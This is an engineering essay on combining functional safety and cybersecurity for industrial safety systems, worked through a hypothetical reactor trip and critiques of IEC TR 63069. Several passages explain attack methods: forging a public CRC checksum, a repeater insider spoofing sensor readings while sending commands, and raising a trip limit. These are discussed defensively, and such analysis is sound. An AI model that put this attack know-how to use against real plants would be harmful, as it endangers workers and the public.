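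One of these assumptions is that defending the network alone will make the safety functions resilient. According to BSI, one sign of this mistake is a risk assessment that concentrates on firewall audits. At the reactor, such an audit would cover the link between the safety and control zones but not the USB drives, the equipment room or the key switch. Another card warns that a firewall does little if it or the systems behind it are misconfigured. An audit that only confirms the firewall is there would not detect the misconfiguration.

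The card entitled "Insiders aren't real" concerns the third row of the table, where the perimeter column is empty. Its warning sign is a set of attack scenarios with no insider. BSI refers to data showing that insider attacks are becoming more common but gives no figures. Srinivasan and Karimi list one such attack from 2000, in which an insider used radio access to the control system of a wastewater plant in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and released 265,000 gallons of untreated sewage.

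A related assumption is that everything a system depends on is inside its boundary and every adversary is outside it. The reactor depends on the company that made the safety controller and on everybody who handled it on the way to the plant. BSI warns that someone in the supply chain could have tampered with a product before delivery. None of the countermeasures in the table would stop this, so the specialists need to add one or state that they have excluded the threat.

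BSI also argues that keeping a safety system fixed while a security shield around it adapts to new threats cannot work well, partly because security restricts the design of the safety system itself. The reactor illustrates this restriction. Its key switch and second proof of identity are features of the safety controller. Security specialists cannot add them from outside, so the safety engineers have to buy a controller that has them.

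### Ladkin's completeness criticism

Somebody assesses the security risks and chooses countermeasures before the safety engineers assume that security is effective. Ladkin's main objection is that IEC TR 63069 does not necessarily spell out this first step, although everything else depends on it.

Ladkin accepted that engineers may assume security if somebody has tried to provide it. But he found no suggestion in the report that the security assessment "has to be evaluated for completeness", and he called it "inappropriately rash" to assume that the environment suffices without an explicit check. In his 2020 paper, he described the report's threat-risk assessment as an incomplete type of security-risk analysis and illustrated the weakness with an example from experience.

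IEC 62443-3-2 partly answers this criticism. It sets out the missing first step in detail and requires the specialists to compare the remaining risk with what the company tolerates, but this comparison covers only the threats on their list. The standard calls for a comprehensive list, but none of the thirteen steps in the detailed assessment tests whether the list is complete.

The team can find some gaps by walking around the plant and comparing the equipment with the asset register. BSI warns that registers at larger and older sites are often incomplete, and treats finding forgotten systems that control important equipment as a warning sign. The team can also check that every listed threat has a countermeasure. The change that Ladkin proposed for IEC 61508 would have made a similar check compulsory, since the team would have had to fulfil security requirements addressing every vulnerability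 it had identified. Nobody can show that the list contains every threat, and BSI acknowledges that even a recognised method does not guarantee a complete list.

A security assessment may omit the safety equipment itself. VDMA's *Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), a guide from the German machinery industry, applies IEC 62443-3-2 to a model plant. To stay short, it covers only three or four threats per asset, does not assess conduits and leaves out safety systems. The guide acknowledges these limits and recommends a dedicated assessment for plants with safety systems. But a company that followed only this guide could give its safety engineers a finished security assessment that omitted the reactor trip.

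A defender of IEC TR 63069 could reply that clause 4.2 allows defence in depth. The key switch blocks program changes even if the attacker reached the controller by a route that nobody listed. Countermeasures close to the safety function therefore depend less on a complete list of routes than perimeter countermeasures do.

This reply is good but incomplete. The key switch does not protect against false pressure readings, because they leave the program unchanged. Locked doors do not stop the employee in Ladkin's repeater example, and nobody orders encryption for a link that the assessment omits. Layers can also share a weakness, for instance if one engineer has the password, the key and the authority to silence the alarm. Defence in depth limits the harm from an incomplete list, but it does not replace the check that Ladkin wanted.

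### What the safety engineers should receive

IEC 62443-3-2 requires the specialists to write a specification that includes zone drawings, the threats, the risk that the company tolerates and assumptions about the surroundings. Safety engineers need a short extract stating what they can rely on. The contents recommended below are drawn from the criticisms by Ladkin, Thomas and BSI, not from IEC TR 63069.

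| Item | Entry for the reactor trip |
|---|---|
| Scope | The trip, the safety zone, the safety engineering zone and their conduits |
| Threats and attackers covered | Attackers up to level 3; stolen password; infected USB drive; one dishonest engineer; false reading from one transmitter |
| Threats and attackers excluded | Attackers at level 4; two engineers acting together; altered software in a new controller |
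| Evidence | Asset register checked on site; a countermeasure for every threat covered; test results, due before start-up |
| Owner | Plant manager for the remaining risk; a named security engineer for the countermeasures |
| Expiry conditions | A new connection to either zone; new controller software; a newly discovered vulnerability; one year without a review |

The exclusions are probably the most useful entry. A safety engineer who learns that nobody has dealt with altered controller software can add a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens at a set pressure and contains no software. If the company decides against the valve, the plant manager must knowingly accept the risk. IEC 62443-3-2 leaves this decision to management because the experts who assess the risk usually lack the authority to accept it.

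The entry for the owner must name whoever looks after the countermeasures once the plant is running, who is often not the person who chose them. In a white paper on IEC 62443, Niemann (2025) assigns the threat analysis and the defence-in-depth concept to the system's planner, and the asset inventory and software updates to the plant's owner.

Expiry conditions are necessary because the protection can weaken after the hand-over. IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023), a specification on security for the safety-related control systems of machines, provides a precedent for them. One annex covers events that should trigger a new security risk assessment, and another covers the information that suppliers, manufacturers, integrators and users pass to one another.

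The company should restrict access to the completed document, since the list of exclusions would also tell an attacker where to start.

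## Analysing safety functions on the assumption that security holds

Once the security specialists have handed over their work, the safety engineers can calculate the probability that the reactor trip fails as they always have, counting only accidental failures. The result is sound for accidents but can be far too optimistic for the plant as a whole, because even a small probability that an attacker has disabled the trip can exceed the calculated probability of accidental failure.

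### The calculation that the principle permits

Suppose the company wants the trip to do better than the 0.002 it needs and fits a second shut-off valve, so that either valve can stop the feed. As before, the figures are only illustrative. The valves' contribution to the PFD falls from 0.0015 to 0.0002, most of which comes from faults that could affect both valves at once. The transmitters still contribute 0.0002 and the controller 0.0001, so the total is 0.0005, in the SIL 3 band. The cooling fails once in 10 years. The rate of dangerous events, in which the pressure passes the limit and the trip does not act, is therefore:

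0.1 per year × 0.0005 = 0.00005 per year

That is one burst vessel in 20,000 years, when the company would tolerate one in 5,000.

The second valve and the three transmitters help because two valves seldom stick at the same time and transmitters seldom fail together. But an attacker can bypass all of them by raising the trip limit. The controller then never signals the valves to close, so the equipment that took the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 3 makes no difference.

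One of BSI's cards concerns this habit of modelling a system as a set of components that fail at the rates seen in the past. BSI says that digital technology does not generally fail that way, especially when an adversary is at work, and treats heavy reliance on generic failure tables as a warning sign. Past failures are a good guide to how often a valve sticks but a much poorer guide to how often the controller's program fails, so the 0.0001 for the controller is probably the least trustworthy number in the sum, even if nobody ever attacks the plant.

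### Adding the chance of an attack

Let q be the chance that an attack has disabled the trip when a demand arises. The trip then fails in one of two ways. Either the attacker has disabled it, or the attacker has not and the equipment fails anyway:

Effective PFD = q + (1 − q) × 0.0005

If q is 0.01, the effective PFD is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0005, or about 0.0105. Other values of q give these results:

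| q | Effective PFD | Band | One burst in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | 20,000 years |
| 0.0005 | 0.0010 | Border of SIL 3 and SIL 2 | 10,000 years |
| 0.0015 | 0.0020 | SIL 2 | 5,000 years |
| 0.01 | 0.0105 | SIL 1 | 950 years |
| 0.1 | 0.1005 | Just outside SIL 1 | 100 years |
| 1 | 1 | None | 10 years |

If an attacker has disabled the trip on 1 demand in 100, bursts become 21 times as frequent and the trip drops two bands, from SIL 3 to SIL 1. To stay in SIL 3, the fraction of demands on which the trip is disabled, q, has to be below about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

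We can read q as a share of time. If cooling failures are independent of attacks, a q of 0.0005 allows attackers to disable the trip for about four hours a year on average. If nobody notices a raised trip limit until the yearly test, half a year later on average, attackers may succeed no more than once in 1,000 years. If an alarm reports the change and somebody corrects it within an hour, the trip could stay in SIL 3 with four such attacks a year. On these assumptions, a quick alarm improves the trip far more than another valve would.

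Experience at the plant cannot confirm that q is this small. At one demand every 10 years, the reactor would take 20,000 years to reach 2,000 demands. For valves, engineers solve the same problem by pooling records from many plants, but past attacks are a poor basis for forecasting when attackers learn from each other and from the defences they meet.

### Attacks that also cause the demand

The formula only works if attacks and cooling failures are unrelated, and an attacker has every reason to connect them. Let a be the yearly rate of attacks that disable the trip and switch off the cooling together. This rate adds directly to the total:

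Dangerous events per year = 0.1 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.0005] + a

Suppose q is zero and such a combined attack succeeds once in 1,000 years, so that a is 0.001. The total is 0.00105 bursts per year, which is again about 21 times the original figure. If the company buys equipment ten times as reliable, with a PFD of 0.00005, the hardware moves from SIL 3 to SIL 4, but the total falls only to 0.001005, a reduction of about 4%.

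The alarm is also much less useful here. An hour is short compared with the years an attacker would have to wait for the cooling to fail, but an attacker who switches the cooling off may need only minutes.

An intruder can also make the reactor more dangerous without touching the trip. Ladkin's chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* gives the example of a device that cuts off the electricity when current leaks. Experience suggests that the device malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis uses that estimate. An intruder who reprograms the device every time it is repaired can raise the frequency to once a day. At the reactor, an intruder who switched off the cooling every month would cause about 12 demands a year. With a PFD of 0.0005, the reactor would burst about once every 165 years, even though the trip works as well as before. The engineers would also be using the wrong scale, since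 the bands for PFD apply only to safety functions that face no more than about one demand a year.

### Reasons for leaving attacks out

Although q matters a great deal, Hunter again argues that nobody can estimate it well enough to include it in the calculation, given unknown vulnerabilities, attackers of unknown skill and new routes of attack.

He discussed this for railway interlocking, where he took SIL 3 to mean a failure probability below 0.0001. That is the upper limit for SIL 4; the limit for SIL 3 is 0.001, but the correction does not change his argument. His post also reads "SIL does directly relate to SL", where SL is the security level, which fits the sentence before it only if he left out a "not".

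Hunter treats q as a number that nobody can determine, and Ladkin doubts that it is suitable for engineers to use at all. His chapter follows a vulnerability through five levels. At the reactor, the vulnerability might be a flaw in the safety controller that lets a certain message change the trip limit.

1. The flaw exists, but nobody knows of it.
2. Somebody knows of it, but not what would trigger it.
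3. Somebody knows what would trigger it, but not how to make that happen.
4. Somebody has a working method of attack.
5. The attack is installed in the controller and waiting.

Up to the third level, the controller goes wrong only if it encounters the flaw by accident, and engineers can reasonably ask how often that happens. At the last two levels, whether it goes wrong depends on whether a person has the motive and the access. Ladkin asks how probable it is that this person has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to break something. The danger can rise steeply from one day to the next without any change at the plant.

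This argument is good, but it proves slightly less than Ladkin wants. Safety engineers already put figures on human behaviour, such as the chance that an operator misses an alarm, even though a quarrel with a lover can affect an operator too. The better reason for treating attacks differently is that attackers, unlike operators' mistakes, adapt to the safety system. An attacker who finds the workstation locked will look for another way in, and the old figure for q then describes an attack that nobody will attempt.

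Ladkin and Hunter therefore agree that q does not belong in the sum, though they disagree about the guiding principle. Hunter concludes that safety engineers should proceed on an assumption about security. Ladkin wants an additional analysis that starts from the hazards the safety engineers have found. It would grade each vulnerability by how few obstacles remain between it and the hazard, and by how severe the hazard is. The company would learn which flaws to deal with first, but would not get a burst frequency. Some researchers, including Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik (2019) in *Integrated Functional Safety and Cybersecurity*, instead propose an integrated analysis of safety and security under IEC 61508 and IEC 62443.

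### Zero or one?

Leaving q out of the sum has the same effect as setting it to zero, the lowest possible estimate. Hunter's reasons do not support that estimate. An unknown vulnerability, an unexpectedly skilled attacker and a new route of attack all make q larger than the defenders think, so they are reasons to distrust a low estimate.

Hunter's own fault-tree rule, which treats an element with an unknown probability of failure as certain to fail, supports the opposite conclusion. He adds that an attack on a vulnerability need not lead to danger, but that engineers must assume it can. Taken literally, this makes q equal to 1, the value the security specialists assume in their initial assessment.

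Setting q to 1 is cautious but not much use as a forecast. A plant with its workstation in a locked room would get the same figure as one with its workstation on the internet, so the company would get no credit for any countermeasure. It would also have to protect the vessel without software. A spring-loaded relief valve might do this at the reactor, but Mentré's railway interlocking has no obvious equivalent.

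Setting q to zero is defensible as a condition of the calculation, but not as a forecast. In the formula, 0.0005 is the chance that the trip fails given that no attacker has disabled it. The safety engineers can calculate this without knowing q, and they are the right people to do it. Multiplying 0.0005 by the demand rate gives one burst in 20,000 years, but it would be a mistake to give the plant manager that figure as the total burst rate, because it counts only bursts caused by accidental failures.

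They could avoid the mistake by calculating the burst frequency twice, first with q = 0 and then with q = 1. With the trip alone, the vessel would burst once in 20,000 years in the first case and once in 10 years in the second, so almost all of the protection depends on security. Adding a relief valve that fails on 1 demand in 100, independently of the trip, would reduce these frequencies to once in 2 million years and once in 1,000 years. The second figure still misses the company's target, but a successful attack on the trip is no longer enough to burst the vessel. Comparing the two cases shows the plant manager how much the result depends on the security assumption, and nobody has to guess how often attackers succeed.

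A third useful number is the value of q above which the trip misses its target, about 0.0015 here. The specialists cannot certify that q is below this value, as Hunter concedes for safety targets in general. But they may be able to tell that q is clearly above it, for instance if suppliers can reach the workstation from outside with a shared password.

### Checksums

Safety engineers make the security assumption most often, and notice it least, when they design communication links. Electrical noise can change a pressure reading on its way to the controller. The usual defence is a checksum, most commonly the cyclic redundancy check (CRC) from Ladkin's repeater example. In essence, the sender divides the message by a fixed number and sends the remainder with the message.

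As an example in ordinary arithmetic, suppose the fixed number is 97 and the reading is 1,204. The remainder is 40, so the sender transmits 1,204 and 40. If noise turns the reading into 1,284, the receiver divides by 97, gets a remainder of 23 instead of 40, and rejects the message. About 1 random change in 97 would go undetected because the remainder happened to match. Real checksums are much longer. With a well-chosen CRC of r bits, the chance that a corrupted message passes is at most 1 in 2^r, which for 32 bits is about 1 in 4 billion.

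Engineers calculate such figures using a model of the noise. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) describes the usual model, in which noise is equally likely to flip any bit of the message. Engineers have to assume that it flips 1 bit in 100 unless they can prove that the channel is better. This assumption is very pessimistic about noise, but the model leaves out deliberate changes. An attacker who wants the reading to be 900 can divide 900 by 97, get the remainder 27, and send both 900 and 27, which the receiver will accept every time.

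The attacker needs to know only how the checksum is calculated, which is normally public. *TRAKS* (Thomas et al., 2018; unconnected with Martyn Thomas's criticism of IEC TR 63069), a University of Birmingham paper on railway signalling, gives the example of the balise, a device between the rails that sends a passing train its position and may also send the speed limit. The train checks this data with a publicly known CRC, which serves only to detect errors.

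### What OPC UA Safety leaves to its surroundings

OPC UA is a standard way for industrial equipment from different manufacturers to exchange data. OPC UA Safety adds a layer for messages on which a safety function depends. It works like this, according to OPC Foundation's *OPC UA Safety* (2026):

1. The receiver sends a request with a running number.
2. The sender replies with the data, its own identifier, the same running number and a checksum.
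3. The receiver recalculates the checksum, then checks the identifier and the number. It also checks that the reply has arrived in time.
4. If a check fails, the receiver discards the message. It can tolerate an isolated error, but at SIL 3 a second error within an hour makes it replace the data with safe substitute values.

These checks are good enough for safety functions up to SIL 4. The designers assumed that the network may corrupt, delay, repeat, lose or misdirect any message, and built the receiver to detect these errors. The switches and other network equipment in between therefore have no safety requirements to meet and need no functional safety assessment.

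For attacks, the designers assume the opposite. As mentioned earlier, this specification leaves security to the final application. OPC Foundation says that application needs "an appropriate security environment", using the same term as IEC TR 63069. An earlier wording stated more directly that the specification has no meaningful application unless somebody adequately reduces the risk from malevolent attacks.

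The specification's table of communication errors could give a hasty reader a different impression. One of the errors is "masquerade", which sounds like an attacker impersonating a sender. But the OPC Foundation's list of causes consists of random errors, hardware faults and systematic malfunctions, none of them deliberate. The checks have different value against accidents and against somebody who can read and alter the traffic:

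| Check | What it catches | Why it does not stop an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Corruption by noise | Anybody can recalculate it |
| Identifier | A reply from the wrong device | Every reply contains it, so it is not secret |
| Running number and time limit | Old, lost or late messages | They do not prove who answered |

The last column applies only if the underlying connection is unprotected. The compliance testers assume it is protected, which may be true of a given plant, but a certificate for the safety layer is not evidence that the connection is protected.

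This division of labour is reasonable for a protocol, because its designers cannot know where people will use it. The specification also assigns the job to somebody by requiring a threat and risk analysis. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026), which the OPC Foundation issued jointly with three other protocol organisations, gives users some help with that analysis. It follows the risk-based approach of IEC 62443 and covers physical security and secure zones.

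### What security researchers found

Researchers have successfully attacked safety protocols in practice, as the arithmetic would suggest. OPC UA Safety takes its safety measures from an older protocol called PROFIsafe. In *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control*, Åkerberg (2009) showed that an attacker could interfere with PROFIsafe communication and take control of safety-critical devices. He wrote that process plants at that time had no further security measures to protect such communication once someone was past the firewalls. His result shows that safety checks of this kind are no substitute for security, but it is old and concerns a different underlying network, so it does not show that a well-configured OPC UA Safety link is open to the same attack.

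Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, analysed six attacks on a radio protocol for sensors and actuators. The protocol's specification then included no security measures. In three of the attacks, the attacker floods, jams or replays messages, and the equipment goes to its safe state. Doebbert and colleagues rated these as having no safety impact, because production stops but nobody gets hurt. In the other three, the attacker gets the receiver to accept false data, so the safety function may act on a false reading. Doebbert and colleagues note that safety analysis does not consider this case.

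For the reactor, the safety engineers' work already covers an attacker who merely cuts the link, provided that losing the link closes the valves. They need the security assumption for an attacker who sends messages that look correct.

An authentication tag is a countermeasure to this. It resembles a checksum, but the sender calculates it with a secret key, so an attacker without the key has to guess. Doebbert and colleagues calculated that an attacker with three guesses at a 32-bit tag has about a 7 in 10 billion chance of success. This is a rare case in which somebody can calculate part of q. The rest is as uncertain as before, because an attacker who has stolen the key or taken over the sensor does not have to guess.

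The authentication can also be weak. *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS* (2017) examined the European train control system, in which three layered protocols protect messages between trains and the trackside. Each protocol had weaknesses, and together these could allow an attacker to forge control messages, so engineers would have been wrong to set q to zero on the grounds that there were three layers of protection.

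### The controller and the turbine

In Ladkin's example of a controller and a turbine in separate buildings, the messages have a checksum but no encryption. If the checksum had 32 bits, the engineers could correctly report that no more than about 1 corrupted message in 4 billion would go unnoticed, but the employee at the repeater would still get his false messages through every time.

The cables carry sensor readings in one direction and commands in the other. If both pass through the attacker's repeater, he can speed up the turbine while the controller receives normal speed readings. This is the combined attack from the reactor calculation, which creates a demand on the safety function and defeats it at the same time. Improving the sensors or the controller would not make this attack rarer.

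Ladkin's engineers and the designers of OPC UA Safety both leave it to others to deal with attacks, but the OPC UA Safety designers put this in writing and require an analysis of the final system. In Ladkin's example, nobody tells the security specialists that the link depends on them. The hand-over document would not solve this, because it goes from the security specialists to the safety engineers, and this information has to go the other way.

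The safety engineers should therefore send the specialists a list of the checks that work only against accidents. For the cable between the buildings, the entry could be: "The checksum detects noise. Anybody with access to a repeater can forge readings and commands." The specialists could then ask for authentication tags, or at least lock the repeaters and watch who opens them. Without that entry, they may see a checksum in the design and conclude that the link is already protected.

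## Checking that countermeasures do not degrade safety functions

A countermeasure can damage the safety function it protects. For example, authentication tags would stop the employee at Ladkin's repeater, but they take time to calculate, and a controller that loses the secret key will reject genuine messages as well as forged ones. Hunter endorses comparing this problem to autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack the body.

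A plant can use two of the guiding principles in IEC TR 63069 to check how countermeasures and safety functions affect each other. For "protection of security implementations", a reviewer asks whether an attacker could use each safety feature to bypass a countermeasure. For "compatibility of implementations", the reviewer asks whether each countermeasure could block a safety function, delay it or trigger it unnecessarily.

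### The rule on essential functions

IEC 62443 contains a matching rule. Clause 4.2 of part 3-3, which covers whole control systems, is titled "Support of essential functions" (IEC, 2013), and part 4-2, which covers individual components, uses the same title. Essential functions, such as the reactor trip, are those that a plant needs for safety, for environmental protection or to keep the controlled equipment available.

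In *Industrial communication networks*, a synopsis of part 3-3, the Bureau of Indian Standards states that security measures should not have the potential to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. The bureau adds that ordinary office security, as companies often install it, does have this potential. For example, many office computers lock an account after several wrong passwords. On the reactor's operator screens, the same setting could lock out the only person on shift during an emergency.

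Somebody has to decide which functions are essential. The bureau gives engineering support as an example of a function that may not be essential, and accepts that a security action may interrupt such a function for a while. Under this rule, the reactor's workstation could refuse all logins for an hour, but the trip could not stop working for that long. Huehn, who develops safety products, writes in *Terminology in IEC 62443* that people keep confusing essential functions with whatever the customer buys the product for. If every function counted as essential, security specialists could hardly restrict anything. Huehn suspects that essential functions are rarer than many people believe, but he is very unsure.

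In practice, he says, the rule means that an emergency stop has to work without a password. The next version of part 4-2 seems likely to keep this. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment out for public enquiry, calls it essential that identification and authentication do not prevent local emergency actions. It also lets an authorised user switch off the login on a component in a room with controlled access, to support critical operations. The reactor's operator screens could then stay unlocked, but the control room door would have to keep unauthorised people out in place of the password, and whoever looks after the door would need to know that.

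Taken literally, a ban on the "potential" for harm would rule out almost every countermeasure. EU Rail, a European partnership for railway research, took a more practical approach in *Support for Essential Functions* (2026). It reviewed its own security requirements and listed 26 that affect essential functions. More than half reduce availability, for instance by cutting a connection or locking a screen. EU Rail kept these requirements and paired each with a measure to limit the harm.

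### Are railway cases any use here?

Hunter illustrated both principles with failures at a railway interlocking. Ladkin called this a rotten example because nobody can fence off a railway. He also argued that dividing a railway into zones adds nothing, since each railway system would be its own zone. The demands on interlocking vary enormously, he said, from dense European networks where it has to be practically perfect to Australian lines with blocks a few hundred miles long and a few trains a week. He wanted an example from the process industries.

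Railways have their own cybersecurity specification, *Railway applications*, which covers signalling, so a railway engineer would probably not start from IEC TR 63069. But railway and industrial cybersecurity are less separate than Ladkin suggests. According to EU Rail's *Cybersecurity specifications explanatory note* (2025), its template for product documentation is meant to satisfy two parts of IEC 62443 as well as the railway specification. Most of Hunter's failures do not depend on fences and can happen at the reactor, which is the kind of example Ladkin asked for.

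### Safety features that help an attacker

A company whose supervisor keeps the key to the safety controller might leave a spare in the control room for nights when the supervisor is away. The spare makes the plant easier to run in an emergency, but it weakens security because a dishonest engineer can use it without asking anybody. Emergency passwords create the same problem. To find such weaknesses, a reviewer can list every way of reaching the controller without the usual countermeasures, try each one, and check whether the access is recorded and ends automatically.

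EU Rail sets a limit of this kind on screen locks. If a screen controls an essential service, a supervisor must be able to override the lock for a configurable time or sequence of events. Ladkin's objection is somewhat persuasive for railways, because a stolen key is more dangerous when the equipment stands beside miles of open track than when it is inside a guarded plant.

Postponing patches also harms security. Safety engineers have a good reason to postpone them, because a patch could change the behaviour of a controller they have already tested. But until the patch is installed, the controller has a publicly known flaw. To check for such flaws, the plant has to compare the installed software with the supplier's list of known vulnerabilities and name a countermeasure for every flaw left open. It has to repeat this check for as long as it operates.

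Installing the patch at the wrong moment harms safety. EU Rail counts updates among the requirements that reduce availability, since a device cannot perform its essential functions while it is being updated. It proposes a procedure in which technicians update a safety system only when configuration mode is enabled. At the reactor, technicians could install the patch during the yearly shutdown and test the trip again before start-up.

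### Countermeasures that harm the safety function

False detections harm safety when they block legitimate messages, which could happen after a patch to security software. The reactor is especially exposed because its trip rarely acts. A month of recorded traffic will contain no pressure reading above the trip limit, so a filter trained on it may reject the readings that should close the valves. Replaying last month's traffic will not reveal this problem, so the test has to include high readings, failed transmitters and any other condition that occurs once in 10 years.

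Hunter also warns about untested security changes to the configuration of network switches. At the reactor, such a change could cut the transmitters off from the controller. EU Rail gives several examples of small errors that can cause this kind of failure. In one, its components drop a connection if the other device's name or address does not match that device's certificate (a digital identity document with an expiry date), so one mistyped entry can cut off a working device. EU Rail proposes training the staff, which helps but does not prevent every typing error. A better check is to try the change on a copy of the network, apply it during a shutdown, and then raise the pressure signal to see whether the valves close.

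Another EU Rail requirement denies network access to any component whose serial number is missing from the asset inventory. This keeps out counterfeit equipment, but it also blocks a genuine transmitter that a technician fits during the night if nobody has entered its number. Rehearsing an urgent replacement with only the night shift present would show whether this can happen.

Penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, can block a safety function or trigger it by accident if the system is live. Testing on a bench or during a planned shutdown avoids this, but the bench must have the same equipment and settings as the plant, or a pass is weak evidence about the plant. For flooding a device with traffic, a common attack, EU Rail recommends saturating the network for at least a minute and then checking for normal operation after 30 seconds. This tests whether the device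 recovers, but the reactor trip has to act within about two seconds and could fail to do so during the minute-long flood. The testers should therefore also raise the pressure signal while the flood is still going on.

Expired or revoked certificates harm safety when they block access in an emergency or stop two devices from communicating. A list of expiry dates shows when this could happen but not how it would affect the plant. An engineer can find out by setting the clock forward on a test copy of the system. The valves may close, which loses production, or the controller may keep using the last pressure reading it received, which means the trip no longer works.

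EU Rail's components request new certificates a set number of days before the old ones expire. Where a safety connection has two channels, they renew certificates for one channel at a time so that the other keeps working. Revocation is harder because it is meant to cut off a device that an attacker may control. EU Rail requires a component to end any connection that uses a revoked certificate, and asks the railway to define a process that revokes certificates within a predetermined time. A component must also refuse a new connection when it cannot obtain valid revocation information. A fault in the service that supplies this information could therefore stop healthy devices from connecting, so the reactor's reviewer would have to switch off that service as well.

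### A delay that passes one test and fails another

Delays are easy to overlook because everything still works, only more slowly. Suppose the trip has to finish within 2,000 milliseconds (ms) of the pressure passing the limit. Measuring, processing and closing the valves take 1,500 ms and communication takes 100 ms, for a total of 1,600 ms. The controller also has a communication watchdog, a timer that closes the valves if no valid message arrives within 150 ms.

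The security team now adds encryption and a filter between the transmitters and the controller. The result depends on the added delay and on the watchdog:

| Added delay | Watchdog | Communication | Whole trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 150 ms | 100 ms | 1,600 ms | Works |
| 60 ms | 150 ms | 160 ms | 1,660 ms | Needless shutdown |
| 60 ms | None | 160 ms | 1,660 ms | Works |
| 500 ms | 150 ms | 600 ms | 2,100 ms | Needless shutdown |
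| 500 ms | None | 600 ms | 2,100 ms | Trip is 100 ms too late |

An extra 60 ms stops the plant because communication then takes 10 ms longer than the watchdog allows. Someone who knows only the 2,000 ms limit could miss this, since the delay uses less than a sixth of the 400 ms to spare. An extra 500 ms without a watchdog is far worse, because the response exceeds the limit by 100 ms and nothing visible happens until the pressure rises.

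The safety engineers could solve the 60 ms case by raising the watchdog timeout. If messages stop just as the pressure passes its limit, the controller waits for the full timeout before it acts, so the timeout plus the other 1,500 ms must not exceed 2,000 ms. The timeout can therefore be at most 500 ms, and 200 ms would do here. But if the delay is 500 ms and a technician sets the timeout to 700 ms to stop needless shutdowns, the shutdowns stop but the trip takes 2,100 ms, which is dangerously slow.

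The delays in the table also have to be worst-case values. Encryption that adds 20 ms on average may add much more when two devices renew their keys or the controller is busy, and a short test under light load would not reveal the extra delay. EU Rail requires components to limit the resources that security functions use, and suggests monitoring the processor, memory and network over an extended period, under normal load and under stress.

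### Squair's question

Squair asked how security engineers could tell which countermeasures harm safety if safety engineers ignore security, and whether the drafts of IEC TR 63069 assumed that none did. Ladkin replied that the drafters had ignored the point and would have to confront it.

The published report does contain the compatibility principle, so Ladkin's answer is too harsh for the final text, but a principle gives nobody the missing information. In the timing example, a security engineer needs two numbers, 2,000 and 150, and both come from the safety team. For the reactor, the safety team could supply limits like these:

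| Limit set by the safety team | Countermeasures that could break it |
|---|---|
| A valid message reaches the controller within 150 ms | Encryption, filters, authentication tags |
| Readings up to the top of the transmitter's range may be genuine | Attack detection |
| Anybody on site can press the emergency stop | Passwords, screen locks |
| No more than one transmitter is offline at a time | Certificate renewal, updates |

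Such a list only partly answers Squair, because safety engineers may not think to record that high readings are genuine until somebody proposes a filter that would reject them. The two teams therefore also have to review the countermeasures one by one, as EU Rail did with its requirements. For machinery, they can start with a table in IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) that shows how each of the seven groups of requirements in IEC 62443 could affect a safety-related control system.

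This review takes time from people who know the plant, and the company has to repeat it when either side changes something. Letting each profession keep its own method makes this work necessary. A company that won't do the review can still assume that its countermeasures are effective against attackers, but it has no grounds for assuming that they don't degrade the safety functions.

### Must a filter in the path of a SIL 3 function meet SIL 3?

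Squair also asked whether a filter that passes only approved messages to a safety function needs the same level of assurance as the function itself. Ladkin answered "Sure", and called the issue another can of worms.

Under IEC 61508, software in a SIL 3 function needs a systematic capability of 3 (SC 3), a grade for the care its developers took to avoid systematic failures. Developers have to work through tables of techniques, 28 for software architecture alone, and explain to an assessor which they used. According to Ladkin, they also have to produce nearly 60 documents. Most developers of security products do none of this. A filter's security level of 3 does not correspond to SIL 3, because a filter can resist a skilled attacker and still crash on an ordinary message. A company with a level 3 filter and a SIL 3 function may be tempted to claim that the levels do correspond, and Ladkin had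 dealt with that claim at least four times in a few years.

He doubts that SC 3 establishes much either, and finds it unclear what anyone can objectively say about software because it has SC 3. His example is industrial network switches. Customers would expect them to support demanding safety functions, but certain input values could disable them.

Ladkin's "Sure" nevertheless seems too broad. OPC UA Safety puts no safety requirements on the network equipment between sender and receiver, because the receiver detects lost, late and corrupted messages. A filter on that path is also network equipment, so it does not need SC 3 if it can only lose, delay or corrupt messages and the receiver responds to each error by bringing the plant to a safe state.

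The effect of a frozen filter depends heavily on the receiver, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the filter freezes once in 100 years, and the controller has no watchdog and keeps using the last reading. If nobody notices until the yearly test, half a year later on average, the filter adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the trip's PFD of 0.0005. This raises the PFD to 0.0055 and lowers the trip from SIL 3 to SIL 2. With a working watchdog, the controller closes the valves within a fraction of a second of the freeze. This causes one extra shutdown in 100 years and adds almost nothing to the PFD.

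Ladkin's answer is right where equipment cannot safely stop when a message is lost, such as a pump that has to keep running to cool a reactor. He is also right if the filter runs inside the safety controller, where a fault in it could slow or corrupt the trip program. In such cases the company should either develop the filter to the standard of the safety function or move it elsewhere. The filter can also fail by letting a forged message through, but no SIL covers that failure, so it belongs in the security assessment.

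### Settling conflicts

Some requirements still contradict each other after both teams have compared them, such as the opening hours needed for the vending machines and for the guards in Ladkin's airport example. Ladkin wrote the example for the group revising IEC 61508, in response to the claim that safety and security analysis could be completely separate. He asked where any standard required engineers to compare the two sets of requirements and resolve the contradictions.

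The contents list in IEC's edition of IEC TR 63069 shows a clause for this, 7.2 "Trade-off analysis", in the chapter on risk assessment. The clause takes up less than a page, and because the report is not binding, it does not make the check mandatory, as Ladkin's "must" would. The rule on essential functions does more because it gives an order of priority. No essential function depends on the vending machines, so the terminal can close when the guard goes home.

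Engineers can often meet both safety and security needs. The airport could move the vending machines to a hall outside the locked doors. The reactor's designers can do something similar, because the actions people need in an emergency are mostly different from the ones an attacker wants. Pressing the emergency stop brings the plant to a safe state, so it needs no password. If a malicious person presses it, the company loses some production. Raising the trip limit takes the plant away from a safe state and is not urgent, so two people can approve it.

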